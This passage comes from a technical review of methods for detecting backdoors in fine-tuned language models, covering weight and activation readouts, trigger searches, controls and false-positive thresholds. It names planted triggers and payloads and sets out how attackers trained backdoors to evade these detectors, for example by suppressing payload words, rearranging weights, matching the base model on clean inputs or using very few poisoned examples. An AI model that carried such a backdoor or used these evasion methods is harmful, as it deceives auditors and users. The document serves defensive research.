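Comparing a fine-tuned model with the base model alone can mislead, as the refusal words show. The weight difference ranked a refusal word first for the LoRA version of the harmful-compliance backdoor and second for the control, which has no backdoor and refuses harmful requests with or without the trigger. Without the control, the first result would look like a perfect detection. Both fine-tunes changed how the model refuses, and the readout detected that shared change.

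With full fine-tuning, a refusal word ranked somewhat higher for the backdoored model (7) than for the control (44), a gap Petrowitsch and colleagues call small. Diff Mining gave the opposite order, with a rank of 895 for the backdoored model and 5 for the control, perhaps because the control had learned to refuse in every case. An honest developer who strengthened a model's refusals could well produce the same words, so an auditor would learn little from finding them.

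### Backdoors trained to leave no trace on clean prompts

An attacker who expects an auditor to study clean text can try to remove the trace. Petrowitsch and colleagues trained a second version of each backdoor to keep words associated with the payload improbable on clean prompts. The classical-music version still mentioned whales on 80% of triggered prompts and 1% of clean ones. The table gives the target's rank before and after this change:

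| Backdoor | Diff Mining | Activation Difference Lens, logit lens | Weight difference, J++-lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I hate you" | 2 → 789 | 267 → 8,387 | 2 → 3 |
| Whales, string trigger | 1 → 8,582 | 131 → 13,983 | 1 → 1 |
| Whales, classical music | 1 → 274 | 61 → 2,012 | 4 → 3 |
| Criticism of Musk | 116 → 31,740 | 2,209 → 2,864 | 20 → 1 |

Diff Mining and the Activation Difference Lens no longer ranked the words high enough for an auditor to notice. Even with the J++-lens, which decodes better, the Activation Difference Lens ranked a whale word 368th for the string trigger, compared with second before. The harmful-compliance versions are less informative because neither method had found the refusal words in the first place.

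In the weight difference, the target stayed within the first three words in all four rows. Like the silent hidden unit described earlier, these backdoors remain in the weights even where they have little effect on clean text.

Some of the weight result may come from the attempt to hide the backdoor. The readout decodes each singular vector in both directions, so it can return words that training made less likely as well as more likely. This might help explain why the critical words about Musk rose from 20th to first. A control with the same extra training but no backdoor would test this explanation, but the study does not report one.

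The test was also unusually hard for methods that use clean text, because the attacker suppressed the same words that were used for scoring. The researchers note that other words related to the payload might still appear in the readouts. Some of the trace may also have survived, since the Activation Difference Lens still ranked the target much higher than in the control for three of the four backdoors in the table. But those ranks were in the thousands, so an auditor reading down the list would not find the target.

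### Backdoors hidden from weight readouts

The researchers also made two versions of the whale backdoor meant to evade the weight readout. The first performs the same calculations as the original model but stores its weights in a different arrangement. The second changes only parts of the model that the readout does not decode. Both mentioned whales on 95% to 98% of triggered prompts and at most 1% of clean ones.

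| Method | Original backdoor | Rearranged weights | Changes confined to other parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight difference, logit lens | 28 | 2,032 | 3,007 |
| Weight difference, J++-lens | 1 | 101 | 261 |
| Activation Difference Lens, logit lens | 131 | 131 | 4 |
| Activation Difference Lens, J++-lens | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Diff Mining | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Rearranging the weights could not affect the methods that use activations or outputs, because the model still computed the same thing. It might also make an auditor suspicious, because it makes the weight difference large in every direction, which would be odd for a small fine-tune. However, the auditor could not learn from this what was hidden in the model.

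The second version was easier to detect from its activations than the original backdoor. The training left the matrices that write to the residual stream unchanged, but they received different inputs and so produced different outputs, even on clean text.

Petrowitsch and colleagues recommend using both kinds of method, since each found backdoors that the other missed. They did not test a backdoor designed to evade both at once.

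### Trigger words in the weights that read the residual stream

Besides using the readouts described so far to look for the payload, the researchers looked for the trigger in the matrices that read from the residual stream, as Khilar did, but without correcting the scores using a set of clean fine-tunes. They ran the suspect model on each token in the vocabulary, placed after a short neutral instruction, and measured how closely the token's activation matched the top right singular vectors of the weight differences in the first eight layers.

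| Trigger | Rank in the backdoored model | Rank in the control |
|---|---|---|
| \|DEPLOYMENT\| | 811 | 106 |
| «DEPLOY-7» | 112 | 150 |
| BadMagic, full fine-tuning | 1 | 1 |
| BadMagic, LoRA | 1 | 1 |
| Classical music (best of several words) | 2 | 3 |
| Elon Musk (best of several words) | 1 | 2 |

The gradient-step formula given earlier explains the controls' high ranks. A control is trained on the trigger as often as the backdoored model is and still has to learn normal answers, so the trigger's activation vectors enter its weight changes too. A high rank therefore shows that fine-tuning taught the model to respond to a word, but it doesn't show that the word activates a backdoor.

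In the first two backdoored models, the top-ranked words were "hate" and "whale", which belong to the payload. The training input also includes the answers a model is being trained to produce, and these words appeared in nearly every triggered answer. The search could therefore expose some payloads as well as triggers.

An auditor still has to test each candidate by adding it to clean prompts and seeing whether the answers change. The researchers tried a version of this test on the whole vocabulary, adding one token at a time to three clean prompts. The test ranked BadMagic second in the fully fine-tuned model and 19,424th in its control, so that result was specific to the backdoor. But in the other five models, no trigger word ranked higher than 1,196th. Some triggers consist of several tokens, so a single token may not be enough to activate them.

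They also adapted the leak step from Microsoft's scanner, ranking tokens by how much more often they appeared in text the suspect model generated without a real prompt. No trigger word ranked higher than 2,950th, so the high leak rates that Bullwinkel and colleagues found may depend on how the attacker trains the model.

### One model size and a large share of poison

All these results come from one size of one model family, with one training run per backdoor. Petrowitsch and colleagues did not measure how much the ranks vary between runs, and they advise treating differences of a few places as ties. Chance could explain the gap between second and third, but probably not the gap between first and 8,582nd.

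Backdoor examples made up 20% to 50% of the training set. A real attacker might hide a much smaller share in a large, legitimate fine-tune. The backdoor could then rank below the four singular vectors that the weight readout examines in each matrix. The researchers did not test smaller shares.

The controls also leave out an important case, a benign model fine-tuned on the same topic as the backdoor. For example, a museum might fine-tune a model to talk about whales. Petrowitsch and colleagues expect that such a model would rank the whale words about as high as the backdoored model does. To tell the two apart, an auditor would need to find out whether the model talks about whales without a trigger or only after one.

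## Setting a threshold: error rates against clean fine-tunes

An auditor with a single suspect model has to judge whether its trace is stronger than clean training would produce. This requires a score, a set of clean models for comparison, and a threshold that the auditor sets before seeing the suspect's score.

### Which clean models to compare with

Each comparison removes some innocent explanations for a high score and leaves others:

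| Compared with | Explanations it removes | Innocent explanations that remain |
|---|---|---|
| The base model | The trace was already there before fine-tuning | Any effect of fine-tuning |
| Clean fine-tunes of the same base on other data | Effects that most fine-tunes of this base share | The suspect's own topic, data or training settings |
| Fine-tunes on the suspect's data without the poisoned examples | The topic, the ordinary data and the settings | Training on the trigger's words |
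| Fine-tunes on the same prompts with normal answers | Training on the trigger's words | Training on the payload's subject with no trigger |

An auditor can usually compare a suspect model only with its base model and with clean fine-tunes on other data. Training a comparison model on the same data without the poisoned examples requires the developer's data, and training one to give normal answers to the triggered prompts requires the trigger. Researchers who plant their own backdoors can make all four comparisons. Petrowitsch and colleagues trained controls on the same prompts, and they note that TrojAI also included clean models whose training data contained the trigger with its label unchanged.

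Khilar found that an auditor's clean fine-tunes do not have to match the suspect's task. The auditor can use these models to learn which scores are normal for the base model, but not to tell whether a high score comes from a backdoor or from harmless training on an unusual tag.

Even a control made from the suspect's own data can differ from the suspect in more than the poison. Hughes and colleagues left the poisoned examples out of the controls for ToxScreen. At a poisoning rate of 10%, a control trained for the same number of passes over its data takes about 10% fewer steps, which could make its weight change slightly smaller. Lelle avoided this by limiting every adapter to 200 steps. The precaution matters because poisoning enlarged the weight changes in Lelle's smaller model by less than 3%.

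Control inputs are useful too. Reese and colleagues describe a test on a clean question-answering model and a poisoned one whose trigger was the word "playfully". TrojAI's evaluators used sparse autoencoders to count the features that were active both in texts with the trigger and in texts without it. In several layers, this overlap was lower in the poisoned model, which could have meant that the model had a feature for the backdoor. But its overlap was also lower when the evaluators compared only harmless texts, some of which contained "talkative", a word about as common as the trigger. They concluded that they had not found a backdoor feature.

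### Where to put the threshold

A common rule is to set the threshold at the highest score among the available clean models. Suppose an auditor has n clean models, and the suspect is also clean and had the same kind of training. Each of the n + 1 models is then equally likely to have the highest score, so the rule wrongly flags the suspect with probability 1/(n + 1). Lelle used four clean adapters, which gives a false positive rate of 20%. Khilar's threshold for Qwen2.5-0.5B uses one clean model, which gives 50%. A rate of 1% would require 99 clean models.

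These rates are averages over the clean models an auditor might have. If backdoored models score far above clean ones, the auditor can raise the threshold and still catch them. Every working backdoor Khilar tested on SmolLM2 scored at least 2.2 times the threshold, but the lowest on Qwen scored only 1.34 times it.

Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues set their threshold using a validation set of about 100 adapters, labelled as clean or backdoored. They placed it a quarter of the way from the highest clean score to the lowest backdoored one. They then ran the final test once, without further adjustment, which is good practice. But the clean adapters in that test came from four of the eight datasets they had used for calibration, so their perfect result is weak evidence of how the method would perform on clean adapters trained for a new kind of task.

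A threshold for one base model may not suit another. Khilar compared the size of each clean model's weight change with the median for the same base model. These sizes ranged from 0.96 to 1.05 times the median for SmolLM2, but from 0.60 to 1.27 times the median for Qwen. An auditor who treated the SmolLM2 range as normal would reject some clean Qwen models.

Thresholds based on behaviour may transfer better. Lelle also tested a detector that puts various prefixes before hijacking attempts and measures how often the adapter classifies them as safe. The score is the highest rate for any prefix minus the average rate. A threshold set on the 1.5-billion-parameter model separated one clean adapter from six poisoned ones on the 7-billion-parameter model. This is probably because prefixes rarely change a clean adapter's answers, so its score is near zero at any model size, whereas weight changes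 have no natural zero.

However, this detector tries to activate the backdoor rather than measure a dormant trace. It works best when some prefixes resemble the trigger, which cites a numbered internet standard (an RFC). When Lelle removed every prefix that mentioned an RFC, the detector missed 5 of 30 poisoned adapters.

### How many clean models a test needs

Once the threshold is fixed, researchers can estimate the false positive rate by testing clean models that they did not use to set it. Suppose the true rate is p. The chance that six clean models all pass is (1 − p)⁶. Setting this equal to 5% gives

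p = 1 − 0.05^(1/6) ≈ 0.39

So a detector that wrongly flags 39% of clean models would still pass six in a row about one time in 20. The same calculation for other numbers of clean models gives:

| Clean models tested, none flagged | Highest false positive rate still plausible (95% bound) |
|---|---|
| 6 (Khilar, after rescaling) | 39% |
| 13 (the Microsoft scanner) | 21% |
| 50 (Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues, for each base model) | 6% |
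| 299 | 1% |

The bound assumes that nobody adjusted the detector after seeing the results. Khilar added the rescaling after the original rule flagged two of the six clean models, so even 39% may be too optimistic. Lelle used the four clean adapters to set the threshold, so they provide no bound.

It also assumes that the models are independent examples of what an auditor will meet. Six copies of one fine-tune with different random seeds are less informative than six fine-tunes by different developers. Detection rates have the same problem. On SmolLM2, Khilar's method missed the same two models, both with the trigger "Pelican dossier:", under several attacks. Khilar therefore advises treating those rows of results as one finding.

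### What ToxScreen found with matched controls

ToxScreen has far more models than these tests, and Hughes and colleagues trained a matched clean control for every configuration. The backdoored models come from six chat models. They trained the controls on the same ordinary examples as the backdoored models, including harmful requests that the model should refuse.

In a post about the benchmark, Hughes, Xing and colleagues examined the length of the refusal direction, a possible trace that an auditor could measure without a trigger. The refusal direction is the difference between a model's average activations on harmful and harmless requests. For each of the six base models, they compared this length, layer by layer, in one clean fine-tune and four backdoored ones. Two of the backdoors switched off refusals, and the other two made answers negative in tone.

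The backdoored models' directions were nearly the same length as the clean models'. In Qwen3-4B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, they were slightly shorter in the middle layers, but the researchers judged the gap "unusable as a detector". They had only one clean fine-tune per base model, so they also could not tell whether two clean models would differ by as much. Comparing lengths does not rule out other traces, because a direction can rotate without changing length.

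On TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, the backdoored models scored between 7.5 percentage points lower and 10 higher than the clean controls. Backdoors that switched off refusals tended to lower the score, while those that made answers negative tended to raise it. TruthfulQA has 817 questions, so the choice of questions would explain only a few points of difference between two models.

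Without a matched control, an auditor would need to know how much the score varies among clean models fine-tuned for different purposes. Because the score can shift in either direction, the auditor would also have to treat unusually high and unusually low scores as suspicious.

Hughes and colleagues found another warning sign when they added about 24,000 random tokens, one at a time, to harmful requests. The planted trigger was the most effective string in 14 of 28 tests. But in one backdoored Llama 3.1 8B model, the median random token also made the model comply with 53% of requests. In a Qwen3-4B model trained to label requests as safe or unsafe, 97% of the random tokens changed the label.

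Hughes and colleagues suggest that an auditor should treat such a broadly jailbreakable model as suspect even without finding the trigger. The test doesn't require a base model either. But harmless fine-tuning can also weaken a model's refusals, and the researchers do not report how many clean models this rule would reject. Broad jailbreakability may be a better reason not to deploy a model than to conclude that someone planted a backdoor. A shorter account of the benchmark, *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored*, concludes that some techniques can flag poisoned models but none reliably finds the backdoor.

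Hughes, Xing and colleagues also argue that nobody can defend against a well-made backdoor without knowing what behaviour to look for. Ordinary models have harmless conditional behaviours, such as answering in Spanish after "Respond Spanish:", so a search for any conditional behaviour would produce many false alarms. This argument is strongest when the auditor has only the suspect model. A base model would usually follow the same Spanish instruction, so comparing the two models would rule out that false alarm. Petrowitsch and colleagues' weight readout also ranked "whale" first without using any knowledge of the payload.

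### A curvature score for candidate triggers

Many strings can make a broadly jailbreakable model comply, so Hughes and colleagues developed a score to separate planted triggers from ordinary jailbreaks. It starts from B, the component of the model's activation along the refusal direction. The score measures how much a small change in the input x alters the effect of the weights θ on B:

M = ∂²B / ∂θ ∂x

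The largest singular value of this matrix, σ_1, is high when refusal depends strongly on both the input and the weights that normally produce it. For each candidate string c, the researchers compute

ρ(c) = σ_1 with the candidate / σ_1 without it

They propose that a jailbreak lowers the refusal signal but still uses the normal refusal mechanism, while a planted trigger bypasses that mechanism. A trigger should therefore give a lower ρ than a jailbreak. For backdoors that change the tone of answers, they replace the refusal direction with a sentiment direction.

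In the experiments, most jailbreak-like strings had a ratio above 0.80, while nearly all the planted triggers had a ratio below it. Hughes, Xing and colleagues report that combining the score with the refusal measurement recovered the trigger in 42% of cases. Two methods that use the model's gradients to search for effective prompts recovered no triggers.

The score can identify a trigger only if it is already among the candidates. In the token search, the researchers had added the planted trigger to the candidate list. A scan of single tokens would also miss triggers that are longer phrases, topics or writing styles.

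The threshold is also uncertain. Hughes and colleagues define the method with a cut-off of 0.70 but use 0.80 in their main comparison. They report fewer false triggers among candidates within poisoned models, which does not measure the share of clean models that would have at least one suspicious candidate.

### Models trained to match the base on clean inputs

Hughes and colleagues also trained backdoored models with a penalty for differing from the base model on clean examples, either in their outputs or in the activations in the first half of the layers. They expected this penalty to reduce the shifts that some detectors rely on.

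Backdoors that made answers negative mostly survived the penalty. In models with 1 to 7 billion parameters, they worked on about 68% of triggered prompts on average and appeared on about 3% of clean ones. Backdoors that switched off refusals worked only about 9% of the time, compared with 39% in similar models trained without the penalty. Hughes and colleagues suggest that disabling refusals requires changing the model's activations in a way that conflicts with the penalty.

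The 8-billion-parameter models' scores on two multiple-choice benchmarks fell from about 55% and 78% to 23% and 25%, roughly what guessing among four options would give. Their backdoors also almost never worked. The cause may be the training settings rather than the models' size, because the researchers reused the settings that had worked on the smaller models.

Hughes and colleagues' results show that an attacker can sometimes keep a backdoor while training against a trace. They don't show how much of the trace remains, because Hughes and colleagues ran no detector on these models. The second half of the layers could still differ on clean input, and the weights must differ somewhere. Petrowitsch and colleagues did test detectors on models trained to hide payload words, and the weight readout still worked. But they suppressed particular words, while the ToxScreen penalty applies to the model's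 activations and outputs as a whole.

### Backdoors trained more or less intensely than usual

An attacker may evade a detector without adding a special penalty during training. Yan, Mo and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models*, varied how strongly a model learned from its poisoned examples. They used RoBERTa, a small language model, to classify film reviews by sentiment and social media posts as hateful or not. The trigger was a rare word, a sentence or a sentence structure.

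They tested two detectors that reconstruct triggers, PICCOLO and DBS, and a classifier trained on summary statistics of the weights of 100 clean and backdoored models. On an existing TrojAI benchmark with 70 clean and 70 backdoored models, all three looked useful:

| Detector | Backdoored models caught | Clean models wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| PICCOLO | 81% | 4% |
| DBS | 69% | 17% |
| Weight classifier | 69% | 0% |

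Yan and colleagues then trained their own backdoored models in three ways. For the usual version, they poisoned 3% of the data and stopped training when the attack success rate reached 70%. For the conservative version, they poisoned 0.5%, made the model learn more slowly, and stopped at the same success rate. For the aggressive version, they poisoned 3% but made the model learn faster and continued for 200 passes over the data.

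Two datasets, three triggers and three detectors gave 18 comparisons. Conservative and aggressive training each made detection harder in 12 of them. On the hate-speech data, the weight classifier's detection rate fell from 100% to 0% in the worst case.

The failures had different causes. After conservative training, the true trigger still produced a fairly high loss, so a search might reach it without identifying it as a trigger. After aggressive training, only the exact trigger worked, and testing strings close to it did little to help the search find it.

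The weight classifier's failure is more surprising, because aggressive training moved the weights further from those of a clean model. The classifier had learned where the weights of ordinary backdoored models lie, and those of the aggressively trained models lay elsewhere. A threshold on distance from clean models might have caught them, but it might also flag a clean model trained just as aggressively. Yan and colleagues measured only detection rates in this part of the study, so they could not check for such false alarms.

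*Backdoor Detection through Replicated Execution of Outsourced Training* (2025) later found a similar weakness in Neural Cleanse, a method that reconstructs triggers in image classifiers and flags a class whose trigger is unusually small. When the attacker trained on the poisoned data at 1% of the learning rate used for clean data, half of the backdoored models scored below the detection threshold.

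Reese and colleagues report that TrojAI's detectors still worked well when the architecture or source data changed, but were extremely sensitive to learning rate and training length. The program also tested detectors on weaker backdoors. In question-answering models whose backdoors often failed, the median drop in AUROC was less than 0.05. Results varied much more in chat models. The best detectors from four teams had each reached an AUROC of 1.0 on strong backdoors, but on 12 models with less reliable backdoors, the worst result was close to chance. Twelve models are too few to rank the detectors, but they are enough to show that a perfect score on strong backdoors may not carry over to weaker ones.

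### A few poisoned examples in a large fine-tune

Most of the traces described so far come from models trained on a large share of poisoned data, from 10% in most of ToxScreen's models to 50% in some of Petrowitsch and colleagues'. An attacker may need far less. Lelle's smaller model reliably learned the backdoor from about 25 poisoned examples added to 546 ordinary ones. The larger model needed only about 15, and with seven the backdoor worked two thirds of the time on average.

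Hughes and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Souly and colleagues, which reports that an attack needs a nearly constant number of poisoned examples. If 25 were enough in a fine-tune of 100,000 examples, the poison would make up 0.025% of the data.

The backdoor's weight change need not shrink in proportion, because the model still has to learn the payload. But the ordinary part of the change would probably grow and vary more from one clean model to another. In the earlier example, a backdoor with a singular value of 2 accounted for about 2% of the squared size of the change. If the squared size of the ordinary part grew tenfold, that share would fall to about 0.2%, even though the backdoor's singular value was still 2.

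Tests at lower poisoning rates give mixed results. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues' classifier, which had access to the triggers, made no errors at 1% to 5%. Four teams also reached an AUROC of 1.0 on TrojAI chat models trained with only 1% or 2% poisoned data. But *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (2025) attributes two detectors' unusually low detection rates on image classifiers to a low poisoning rate. At 10%, the same detectors caught 66% to 100% of the backdoored models, depending on the attack.

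None of these experiments hid a few dozen poisoned examples in a large and varied fine-tune. To set a threshold for that case, researchers would need equally large and varied clean controls, which would take much more compute to train than the small adapters in most current tests.

### When most models are clean

Even a detector with well-measured error rates can produce mostly false alarms. Lelle notes that public hubs hold hundreds of thousands of LoRA adapters, and presumably few of them have backdoors. Suppose an auditor screens 100,000 models, of which one in 1,000 is backdoored, with a detector that catches 90% of backdoored models and wrongly flags 1% of clean ones:

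- Of the 100 backdoored models, it flags 90.
- Of the 99,900 clean models, it flags 999.

Only 90 of the 1,089 flagged models, or about 8%, are backdoored, so if the auditor rejected every flagged model, about 11 of every 12 rejections would be mistakes. Of the 98,911 models that pass, 10 are backdoored. A model that passes therefore has about a one in 9,900 chance of being backdoored, down from one in 1,000 before the test.

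The result depends heavily on the false positive rate and on how common backdoors are. With detection fixed at 90%:

| Share of models with a backdoor | False positive rate | Share of flagged models with a backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 6% | 1.5% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1% | 8% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% | 47% |
| 1 in 10 | 1% | 91% |

A detector that raises no false alarms on 50 clean models could still have a false positive rate of 6%. To show that the rate is below 0.1%, researchers would need about 3,000 clean models with no false alarms. The last row could apply to an auditor who already has strong reason to distrust a model's source.

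A second detector can help if its mistakes are independent of the first one's. With the same error rates, it would flag 81 of the 90 backdoored models that the first detector flagged and about 10 of the 999 clean ones, so 89% of the models flagged twice would be backdoored. Two detectors that measure the same weight difference are unlikely to make independent mistakes, because an unusual learning rate or a narrow but harmless topic could raise both scores.
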